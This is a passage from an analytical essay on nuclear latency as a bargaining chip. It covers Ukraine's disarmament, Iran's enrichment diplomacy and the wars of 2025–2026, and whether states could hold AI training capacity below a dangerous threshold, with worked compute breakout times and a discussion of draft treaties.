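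The bargaining models have a single buyer, but Ukraine had several, with different interests. The United States mainly wanted fewer nuclear states and had no reason to invade. Ukraine feared Russia most, yet Russia received the warheads, so the sale strengthened the one buyer with a motive to break its promise. The parties kept the promises of money and fuel more reliably because they could deliver both in stages as the warheads left.

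### Could Ukraine have kept the weapons?

Those who think Ukraine had no real option point out that it lacked the launch codes and that its missiles, built to reach the United States, were poorly suited to nearby Russian targets. Ukraine had no plants for enriching uranium, separating plutonium or making new warheads, and the existing warheads would have needed maintenance that only Russia had done. Its economy was collapsing, with inflation above 10,000 percent in 1993, and it relied on Russia for gas and reactor fuel. Keeping the weapons would have brought sanctions and isolation, and perhaps a Russian attack before Ukraine could use them.

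Others reply that the codes would only have delayed Ukraine. Ukrainian troops guarded the warheads, and Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles and their guidance systems. Engineers could have tried to bypass the locks or reuse the bomb material, which is the hardest part of a weapon to make. The historian Mariana Budjeryn, who studied the Ukrainian records, argues that Ukraine could have developed a deterrent from what it inherited, but that the political and economic consequences would have been severe.

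A separate dispute, over whether the weapons would have protected Ukraine, began before Ukraine gave them up. In a 1993 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine needed them to deter Russia, and Steven Miller replied that keeping them would make a war with Russia more likely. Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he felt responsible for persuading Ukraine to disarm.

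Both views can be right, but for different dates. In 1993 Ukraine could not have used the weapons quickly, and trying to take control of them might have provoked the attack it feared. If it had survived that period and borne the consequences of keeping the weapons, it might have had a working deterrent by 2014. Its leaders had to judge whether the country could survive the first few years, at a time when Russia was weak and an invasion seemed unlikely.

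In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said he had told Donald Trump that Ukraine would need either nuclear weapons or NATO membership. He soon added that Ukraine was not building a bomb. The country had a large nuclear power industry but still no enrichment or reprocessing plant, so it had much less to bargain with than in 1993.

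## Iran: leverage, agreement and attack, 2003 to 2026

Unlike Ukraine, which inherited its weapons and gave them up in a single settlement, Iran built its own enrichment plants and has bargained over them for more than twenty years. As far as outsiders know, it has never built a bomb. It reached an agreement in 2015, which the United States left in 2018. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in February 2026.

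### A first suspension, 2003 to 2005

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors who visited in February 2003 found a pilot plant with more than a hundred centrifuge casings, and underground halls meant for about 50,000 centrifuges. Iran was also working on a weapon. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, American officials and the IAEA believe Iran wanted an implosion device for its Shahab-3 missile, and the Americans assess that it halted this work in late 2003.

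In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more sites and information. In return it wanted civilian technology, recognition of its right to enrich, and European help in keeping its case away from the UN Security Council. American troops had just occupied Iraq and were already in Afghanistan, so fear of an American attack may have mattered as much as anything the Europeans offered.

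The suspension kept Iran's case out of the Security Council for more than two years but won Iran little else. In March 2005 its negotiators proposed to start with about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection, but the Europeans wanted none. Iran restarted uranium conversion that August and enrichment early in 2006. Hassan Rouhani, who had led the Iranian team, told a domestic audience that Iran had finished equipping its conversion plant at Isfahan during the talks. Iran was therefore partly buying time, which helps explain why Volpe classifies the 2005 talks as an impasse.

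### More centrifuges and more sanctions, 2006 to 2013

The Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010. Iran kept adding centrifuges, and in February 2010 it began enriching to 20 percent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

Three months later Iran agreed with Brazil and Turkey to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. The United States had backed a similar swap in 2009, when that quantity was most of Iran's stock. By May 2010 Iran had made about as much again, so the swap was a smaller concession and would have left Iran with enough uranium for a bomb after further enrichment. The United States rejected the offer and continued to pursue sanctions.

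By 2013, American and European sanctions had roughly halved Iran's oil exports. In secret talks in Oman, American officials indicated that Iran could keep some enrichment under a final agreement if it accepted strict limits. Under an interim deal that November, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 percent and diluted or converted its 20 percent stock in return for about $7 billion in sanctions relief.

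Sanctions explain why Iran wanted a deal, but not why Washington dropped its demand for zero enrichment. The growth of Iran's programme was probably part of the reason. Eliminating a hundred centrifuges might be a realistic goal, but by 2013 Iran had about 19,000 and a plant under a mountain at Fordow.

### What each side gave in 2015

Iran reached the full agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on 14 July 2015. According to Mint, it limited Iran's enriched uranium to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which contain about 203 kilograms of uranium. The June 2025 figures for centrifuges and uranium come from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

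| | November 2013 | Limit under the 2015 agreement | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich | Over 20,000, many of them faster models |
| Highest enrichment | 20% | 3.67% | 60% |
| Enriched uranium held as gas | About 5,000 kg | 203 kg | 9,040 kg |
| Breakout time (American estimates) | Two to three months | At least a year | Probably less than a week |

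Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015. In January 2016 the other parties lifted their main nuclear sanctions, which let Iran sell its oil freely again and access money frozen abroad. The US Treasury put the usable part of that money at about $50 billion. The agreement was to limit Iran's centrifuges for ten years and its uranium stockpile for fifteen.

Iran ended up with permission to run about 2,000 more centrifuges than it had proposed to start with in 2005, and the United States accepted that it could enrich uranium. Building up the programme also led to years of lost oil sales. If Iran's aim was bargaining power, the build-up won it better terms on enrichment, but few governments would choose to accept such losses in return.

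### American withdrawal and the rise to 60 percent

President Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the agreement's main limits. Later that month his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed twelve demands of Iran, including an end to all enrichment.

Iran kept to the limits for another year. Then, in May 2019, it gave the European parties sixty days to protect its oil sales and banking, and said it would drop some of its commitments if they did not. It repeated this ultimatum several times. This was open compellence, because Iran had working plants, stated a demand and explicitly linked the two. The Europeans set up a payment channel, but their companies feared losing access to the American market more than they feared Iranian centrifuges, so it handled almost no trade.

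In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's earlier weapons work. Iran's parliament responded with a law that ordered more enrichment and less inspection unless sanctions eased. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. It began enriching uranium to 60 percent that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. In June 2022 it removed the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed under the agreement. According to the IAEA, inspectors lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making as a result and will not be able to reconstruct the record.

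The Biden administration tried to restore the agreement in 2021 and 2022. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw from it, which no president can give on his own authority. The talks also stalled over other issues, including an IAEA investigation of undeclared uranium, and ended without a deal.

Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew from 2.4 kilograms in May 2021 to 440.9 kilograms in June 2025. Iran won no lasting relief from American sanctions in those four years. It came closest in 2023, when the United States let $6 billion of Iranian oil money move to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange, then agreed with Qatar a few weeks later to block it.

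### Attack during talks, June 2025

Trump returned to office in 2025 and reopened negotiations, with Oman as mediator. The United States and Iran held five rounds between April and May and planned a sixth for 15 June. The main dispute was again whether Iran could enrich uranium at all.

On 12 June the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement by failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Iran replied the same day that it would open another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States joined on 22 June with attacks on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The fighting stopped on 24 June.

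Israel's government said that Iran was close to a weapon. Three months earlier, the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme suspended in 2003. Both statements could be true if Israel was worried about how little time it would have once Iran decided to build a weapon, since Iran's breakout time was estimated at less than a week.

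### What inspectors can no longer verify

When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium in all forms, including the 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60 percent material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), so the pre-war figure for that material is reliable.

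That stock could supply about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, a figure that Associated Press (2025) also gives. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity, though losses in the tails could reduce the number of bombs to about nine. Iran could make these weapons only if it still has the material and a working enrichment plant, and can complete the later steps.

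Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the material survived. According to Outlook India, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a little over 200 kilograms remained in tunnels at Isfahan, with some more at Natanz. The Isfahan material alone would be enough for four or five bombs. In February 2026, before the second war, satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. Iran refused the agency's request to go inside.

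By June 2026 the IAEA could give no information on the size, composition or location of the stockpile, or on how many centrifuges Iran had. It had visited only the Bushehr power station since the second war began. Iran had declared its new Isfahan plant the day before the first attack. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

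The missing plant matters because 60 percent enriched uranium needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. A hidden plant with a capacity of 1,000 separative work units a year, a fifth of that in the earlier breakout example, could enrich enough of it for one bomb in about three weeks. However, Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed plants (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, 2026). Satellites would detect rebuilding at a known site much more easily than work in a tunnel, though.

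### From the Geneva talks to the June 2026 memorandum

After the first war, Iran used inspectors' access as a bargaining chip. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, then agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections could resume. Inspectors returned to many of the sites that had not been bombed. But Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions later in September, and when the IAEA's Board demanded information about the stockpile in November, Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement.

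The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on inspection. The talks ended without a deal, although a mediator spoke of progress (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again. The opening strikes killed Khamenei, and Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded him. Further attacks damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Khondab.

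During this war, Iran restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf states export much of their oil and gas, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports.

On 17 June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding. The Iranian news site Tabnak published a Persian version of the IAEA's November report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which describes the nuclear terms. The two sides would decide what to do with the enriched uranium in a final agreement, and one option would be to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. According to Outlook India, the memorandum treated dilution as the minimum but set no quantity, enrichment level or timetable. It left enrichment to further talks and allowed sixty days to reach a full agreement.

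The arrangement was in trouble within days. AFP's *Vance in Switzerland for US-Iran talks as Hormuz closed again* (2026) described the strait as shut on 21 June, when US vice president JD Vance had just arrived to negotiate. The next day Vance said the strait was open and Iran would let inspectors back in, according to Iran Herald's *Vance says Strait of Hormuz open, Iran to allow IAEA inspectors back* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later said fighting resumed fifteen days after the agreement. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. On 19 July an Iranian deputy foreign minister said the United States had stopped carrying out all its commitments and Iran was responding in kind. The sixty days ended in mid-August without a final agreement.

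### Deadlock over the uranium

In September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Later that month American and Iranian negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the United States would lift its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026).

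The stockpile then became the main nuclear obstacle. In October Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that "even a particle of enriched uranium will not exit Iran at all", but he did not rule out diluting it at home. A senior Iranian official called the right to enrich a "red line" but said that the two sides could discuss the scale. Trump called for zero enrichment, while Vance asked for a "meaningful" reduction in capacity that would still hold five years later.

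In November Rezaei told a Lebanese broadcaster that Iran had told Russia, a possible destination for the uranium, that it would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 2026). The same article reports that Trump called the war "effectively over" militarily, and that his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, thought economic pressure made major combat unnecessary for now. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). At the agency's board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

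At the start of December the two sides were still passing messages through Qatar and Pakistan. Iran was offering to reopen the strait within 48 hours if the United States first met seven conditions. Trump said he wanted a "real" deal and indicated that he might wait until 2027 to decide on his next military step, according to Wattan's *مضيق هرمز في قلب المواجهة*.

### Did latency bring attacks without deterring them?

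Some prominent figures had expected Iran's enrichment plants to protect it. Fuhrmann quotes former Iranian president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who said that once Iran mastered the nuclear fuel cycle, its neighbours would "draw the proper conclusion" and that "to attack Iran would be foolhardy". Henry Kissinger thought other countries would align themselves more closely with Tehran politically.

Mehta and Whitlark predicted the opposite in 2017, partly to reassure people who feared that a deal leaving Iran its centrifuges would make it more powerful. After two wars within nine months, their forecast looks like the better one, though the attacks came after the agreement had collapsed, which they did not set out to predict.

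The timing of Israel's attack suggests that conventional protection, more than nuclear latency, had kept Iran from being attacked earlier. Iran enriched uranium for nineteen years before anyone bombed its plants, though Israel seriously considered doing so around 2012. A defender of latent deterrence could cite this delay, but Iran also had missiles, and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah had a large stock of rockets aimed at Israel. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah and destroyed much of Iran's air defence. It attacked the following June, when Iran's conventional protection was at its weakest and its nuclear programme at its most advanced. If latency had been deterring Israel, the risk of attack should have fallen as Iran got closer to a bomb.

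The February 2026 attack is even harder to reconcile with deterrence. Iran had uranium that nobody could locate and an obvious reason to build a bomb, so an attacker had to consider that it might already have one or that another war might push it to build one. The United States and Israel attacked anyway. They may have reasoned that Iran would get a bomb if left alone, as Begin did about Iraq in 1981.

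Iran's response has probably further weakened its threat to build a bomb. After two attacks, Araghchi still says Iran's nuclear doctrine has not changed "for now", according to JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile*. Iran may be holding back by choice, or it may be unable to build a weapon under this much surveillance and bombing. Either way, an adversary considering another attack has less reason to expect Iran to respond by building a bomb.

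### Was Iran too close for its promises to count?

Iran's experience up to 2015 fits fairly well with Volpe's view that a state this close to a bomb must give up a lot to get an agreement. In 2003 a suspension was enough to start talks, but the 2015 agreement required Iran to ship out nearly all its enriched uranium and remove two thirds of its centrifuges.

The later demands also appear to fit. In October 2026, Vance asked Iran, "why do you need 60 percent enriched fuel?" A government can answer that the fuel is a bargaining chip, but it then admits that the fuel has no pressing civilian use, which makes its promise not to turn the fuel into a bomb harder to believe.

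The timing of the American demands is a problem for this explanation. Pompeo asked for zero enrichment in May 2018, when Iran was still within the agreement's limits and about a year from a bomb's worth of material. The Europeans had asked for the same in 2005, when Iran had hardly begun enriching. American demands also did not soften after June 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iranian officials said the damage had stopped enrichment. The change between 2015 and 2018 was in the American government rather than in Iran's breakout time.

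Bas and Coe's model, in which a deal comes late and under the threat of immediate war, fits 2015 reasonably well but fits later events poorly. In 2025 Iran was closer to a bomb and the threat of war was at least as credible, but the talks ended in an attack. Israel's part in the decision may explain the difference, since the model has one rival and Iran had two, which disagreed about what deal would be acceptable.

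### How much restraint could others see?

Israel's attack on Iran, six months after Fuhrmann's December 2024 talk, seemed to support his warning about latent states that don't exercise restraint. On this reading, Iran's mistake was enriching uranium to 60 percent and removing monitoring cameras, rather than owning centrifuges.

According to the IAEA, by September 2025 Iran was the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons to have produced highly enriched uranium of this kind. Inspectors had been asking since 2019 about nuclear material at undeclared places. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that in November 2024 the agency's Board expressed "profound concern" that Iran was still not cooperating fully. No one bombed Iran's plants between 2016 and early 2019, when Iran was keeping to strict limits under close inspection.

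But whether Iran counts as restrained depends on which part of Fuhrmann's test one uses. American intelligence saw no decision to build a bomb and no active weapons programme, so Iran was hedging rather than racing, but its visible conduct looked increasingly like preparation. The theory could therefore have classified Iran as either restrained or unrestrained in early 2025. Fuhrmann emphasises what rivals perceive, so he would probably count Iran as unrestrained, but that classification would have been more convincing if made before the attack.

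The bigger difficulty is that Iran's restraint did not secure lasting sanctions relief. The United States restored sanctions in 2018 while Iran was complying with the agreement, and much of Iran's later misconduct was an attempt to regain that relief. Fuhrmann can correctly reply that sanctions are not an attack, but a government considering a similar bargain would still want to know how long the benefits would last.

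Showing restraint has also become more dangerous for Iran since the strikes. If inspectors confirm where the uranium is, governments that might bomb it will sooner or later find out too. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". This claim may be true, though it is also a convenient excuse for hiding material.

### Does the surviving uranium still give Iran leverage?

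*Living with Nuclear Hedging*, by Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran (2015), interpreted Iran's strategy as hedging and treated negotiation as a way to manage Iran's nuclear latency, which no likely deal would eliminate. Bombing has not eliminated it either. Iran still has scientists who know how to enrich uranium, probably some centrifuges, and an unknown share of its uranium.

The June 2026 memorandum is the best evidence that this gives Iran leverage. The United States had wanted the uranium out of Iran, yet it accepted dilution inside the country as a minimum and agreed to discuss enrichment. Dilution would still slow Iran down, although Iran would keep the uranium and could enrich it again. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 separative work units a year would need nearly four months to make enough material for a bomb from uranium enriched to 5 percent, compared with days from uranium enriched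 to 60 percent.

Iran has gained nothing lasting from the uranium since then. By late November Washington was asking for written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stock and never resume enrichment, according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*. By keeping the uranium, Iran can prevent the United States from declaring the nuclear problem solved, but it also gives Washington a reason to maintain the blockade. So far the uranium has been more useful to Iran for blocking a settlement than for getting one on its own terms.

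### Uranium and the Strait of Hormuz

Iran seems to have won concessions in June 2026 in large part because it had closed the strait. In February, while ships still passed freely, Iran and the United States negotiated about the nuclear programme but reached no deal, and the United States attacked. In June, with the same uranium and a disrupted strait, Iran got a signed memorandum that offered sanctions relief as well as nuclear talks. The comparison is rough, because the war had also changed much else, including Iran's leadership.

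The December offer points the same way. Albeu's *Iran offers to reopen the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours* lists the seven conditions as a researcher described them:

- an end to the blockade;
- withdrawal of American forces from the region around Iran;
- an end to American threats;
- an end to the war against Iran and its allies;
- compensation for war damage;
- an end to American sanctions;
- release of frozen assets.

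None of them concerns enrichment, and Iran offers no uranium in return. It is trading the strait for them and leaving the nuclear programme for the talks that would follow.

The two kinds of pressure also differ in timing. Closing the strait hurts other countries immediately by raising the price of oil, and Iran can stop the harm within hours. In the week ending 18 November, shipping through the strait was about 65 percent below its pre-war level, according to Fakti's *Iran keeps plan to reopen the Strait of Hormuz on the table*. A threat to build a bomb concerns harm that might come months or years later, if at all.

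The assurance is also easier to check, because anyone can count the tankers, while nobody can currently count the uranium. But Iran's hold over the strait has provoked the blockade, and Trump claims that the US Navy has "total control" there. Each side is now offering to stop a harm that it began during the war, so even a successful exchange might only return both to where they stood in February.

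If Iran reopened the strait first and negotiated about the uranium later, it would again be bargaining with the nuclear programme alone, as it was when the United States and Israel attacked. Iran seems to understand that this would weaken its position. Araghchi insists that the two sides cannot settle the uranium "in isolation" from other issues.

### Can Washington make a promise that Iran would believe?

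Under the nuclear agreement, Iran received relief from nuclear sanctions for less than 28 months, from January 2016 to May 2018, in exchange for limits meant to last ten to fifteen years. A Security Council resolution had endorsed the agreement but did not prevent the American withdrawal. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, two days before a planned round of talks, and the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026, two days after a round of talks. Araghchi asked in November what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later and the war resumed.

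Attacks during diplomacy make threats as well as promises less effective at persuading Iran to make a deal, because it may expect another attack even if it complies. Suppose its leaders put the chance of another attack at 50 percent without a deal and 40 percent with one. A deal would then reduce the risk by only a fifth, while requiring them to give up whatever protection they think the uranium provides.

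American officials can answer that Iran damaged its credibility first. It hid Natanz, equipped a plant during the 2003 talks and left questions about undeclared material unanswered for years. The strait also closed again within four days of the June memorandum, so each side can accuse the other of breaking it. This distrust does not rule out a deal, but it makes each government want the other to go first. Under Iran's two-day plan, the United States would fulfil its commitments on the first day and Iran would reopen the strait on the second.

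Both governments also worry about the period after Trump leaves office. Vance wants assurance that Iran will not rebuild five years from now, and Iran has reason to fear that another president will reimpose sanctions. A treaty would bind the United States more firmly than a memorandum, but it would need two thirds of the Senate, and a president might still withdraw from it. An American promise would not bind Israel unless Washington was willing to restrain it.

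Small exchanges would help with some of this. Iran could dilute the uranium in batches, with inspectors present, and receive part of its frozen money after each one. If either side cheated, the other would lose only one instalment. But Iran would first have to show inspectors where the uranium is, and it could not take that information back if the bombing resumed. Dilution inside Iran would at least leave it with material to enrich again if the United States broke its word. For the same reason, the United States would prefer that the uranium leave the country.

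## Could a state hold AI capability just below a dangerous threshold?

A country can ship uranium abroad under seal, and inspectors can weigh what remains. A government bargaining with AI capability would instead be promising not to use its chips, skilled staff or computer files. The other side would have to judge how much of a threat these posed and how to check that the promise was kept.

Little published work seems to apply nuclear latency directly to AI. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, propose that Europe acquire "AI latency", modelled on Japan's nuclear industry. Other research on both subjects examines AI's effect on nuclear weapons programmes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a world in which AI tools supply know-how that latent states lack, while detection falls behind. These conditions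 might tempt two or three more of those states to try to build a bomb in secret. In the paper's most extreme scenario, the ten-year risk of undetected proliferation is 76 percent, though this figure is calculated from assumed rates.

### What the state would be holding

A state could have the chips and people to train a dangerous system quickly, but choose not to train it. This training capacity is the closest parallel to an enrichment plant.

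A state could also start training such a system and stop before the end. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, in many small steps, and developers save copies along the way, so the state could later resume from a saved copy. Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium is similar, because most of the enrichment work needed for bomb material is already done.

A state could even finish the system and not use it, as some companies do with their models. The capability would then hardly be latent, because the state would already have it and others would depend on the state choosing not to switch it on. This is closer to Israel's undeclared nuclear arsenal than to Japan's plutonium stockpile.

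Leverage over supplies is different from all of these, because a state that controls chip exports threatens to withhold something others want rather than to use training capacity to create something they fear. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. Neither threat depends on how close anyone is to a dangerous AI system.

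Leverage over supplies also fades as customers find substitutes. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to make its own, although he thought China was probably many years behind. The two kinds of leverage overlap when a supplier stops another state from acquiring training capacity in the first place, much as the United States made South Korea cancel its French reprocessing plant.

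### How chips compare with centrifuges

Nuclear latency worked as a bargaining chip, when it worked at all, because other states could see the plants, broadly agreed on what counted as a bomb, could estimate how long building one would take, and could check whether the state was holding back. Some of the capability also had a chance of surviving an attack. The table applies these conditions to AI.

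| Condition | Enrichment plant | Training capacity | Stopped run | Withheld system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible bottleneck | Large plants with countable machines | Chips and their power supply | Hard to see: a file | Hard to see: a file |
| Recognised threshold | A bomb's worth of material | None agreed | None agreed | None agreed, though tests can show what it does |
| Known delay | Can be calculated from machines and stock | Rough estimate, shrinking each year | Shorter, if others know how far it got | Very short |
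| Verifiable restraint | Seals, cameras and samples | Possible with inspectors at the chips | Very hard, because of copies | Very hard, because of copies |
| Survival under attack | Partial | Data centres are exposed, staff may survive | Good for the file | Good for the file, which still needs chips to run |

Training capacity is the best candidate for such a threshold because it depends on AI chips, which are expensive and specialised, and which few companies can make. Training a leading model takes thousands of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on this bottleneck in its draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. Governments could track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity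 use and whistleblowers.

But the chips that train a model can also run finished models for ordinary customers (inference). Enrichment has civilian uses too, but a sample of uranium can show whether the operator went beyond the level needed for reactor fuel. Inspectors have no equally simple test for a data centre. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring inside them.

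The lack of a threshold is harder to fix. Physics determines roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous AI system. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a precautionary limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. By their figures, training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5×10²⁴, and anyone can download either model. A state's threat to cross the proposed limit would not alarm other states, because developers have already crossed it and released their models.

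A state could instead try to show a rival what its system can do. North Korea did something like this when it handed Hecker a jar of plutonium. But a convincing demonstration of a cyberattack might reveal the weakness it exploits and let the rival fix it. A weaker demonstration would leave the rival unsure what the system can do, as the jar left Hecker unsure whether North Korea had a bomb.

A promise of restraint is especially hard to believe when model weights can be copied. Iran no longer had the uranium it shipped to Russia, but a state that handed over a model's weights, or deleted them in front of inspectors, could have kept another copy. In Volpe's terms, a withheld system makes the threat very credible and the assurance very weak. Theft adds to the problem, because a state cannot promise that whoever stole the weights will show restraint.

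The file containing the model's weights would probably survive an air strike, but the data centre might not. A large data centre needs a great deal of electricity and cooling, so it is hard to hide or bury. That makes it more like the Osirak reactor than the underground enrichment plant at Fordow, although a country with many data centres is better protected because an attacker would have to hit more of them. If the data centres were destroyed, the file would be of little use until its owner found other chips to run it.

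### A worked AI breakout time

For training capacity, one can calculate something like a breakout time, the time from deciding to do a large training run to finishing it. The following example uses a hypothetical country.

Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, each of which can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose the state gets 40 percent of this. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train. A run of that size would take

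5×10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

The example takes only the size of the run from Grok 4 and does not assume that this size marks a dangerous threshold. There are no reliable compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, so the runs that worry governments today could be much larger.

The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability also falls as researchers find better methods. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of about a threefold reduction a year. The table includes both this rate and an assumed faster rate of sixfold a year, with the same chips throughout.

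| Years of better methods | Breakout time at threefold a year | Breakout time at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 days | 145 days |
| One | 48 days | 24 days |
| Two | 16 days | 4 days |

A nuclear state gets closer to a bomb by adding centrifuges or storing uranium, but the state in this example would get closer without buying any chips if it could learn the new methods. To remain 145 days away at the threefold rate, it would have to switch off two thirds of its chips in the first year and two thirds of the rest in the second, leaving about 11,000. Volpe's advice to bargain from a middle range of capability would be hard to follow because the state would keep moving towards the threshold.

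Progress also reduces the value of an unfinished training run. A state that stopped four fifths of the way through would need 29 more days to finish. Two years later, at the threefold rate, it could train an equally capable system from scratch in 16 days. The partly trained model would then be worth little unless the new methods could also speed up the rest of its training. Iran faces no such loss on its stockpile, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

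The chance of cheating grows in the same way. Completing the original run in one year takes about 40,000 chips. After three years of threefold annual gains, about 1,500 would be enough, and a state could hide those much more easily.

Like nuclear breakout time, the estimate covers only one stage. It leaves out failed runs, earlier experiments, further training, safety tests, and turning the model into something an army or intelligence service can use. It also assumes steady progress, which is unlikely. A study cited by Scher and colleagues estimates that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A rival might learn of the next such invention only after it had shortened everyone's breakout time.

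### Treaties that would lengthen the delay

Draft treaties try to keep states further below the dangerous threshold. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

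The limit on chips matters more than the limit on training. The 100,000 chips in the example could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, so a state that expelled the inspectors would pass the training limit the same day. Sixteen chips would take nearly five years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place could make breakout time too short. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them. They still choose monitoring because it would let people keep using today's AI systems.

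Negotiators faced a similar choice over Iran's centrifuges in 2015, and left some running under inspection. But they could rely on the physics of enrichment staying the same, whereas a treaty on chips weakens each year that AI research continues. At the threefold rate, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would match the Grok 4 run after less than six years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on AI methods as well. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, but inspectors would find research much harder to monitor than chips.

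*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes an international agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would set limits on computation, member countries would make those limits law, and chips would report their use directly to the agency as well as to their owners. Research on verifying such agreements has grown, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) offers a taxonomy of verification and enforcement mechanisms.

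A treaty like this might also create a bargaining chip that hardly exists today. It would define a threshold, record how many AI chips each member had and let inspectors confirm that the member was staying below the threshold. A member could then threaten to withdraw and start training, and everyone could calculate its breakout time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves a similar option to members with enrichment plants.

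### Sabotage as an alternative to payment

A government that fears a rival's AI project might prefer sabotaging it to bargaining for restraint. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this threat. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals would respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and because each state would expect this, none would try.

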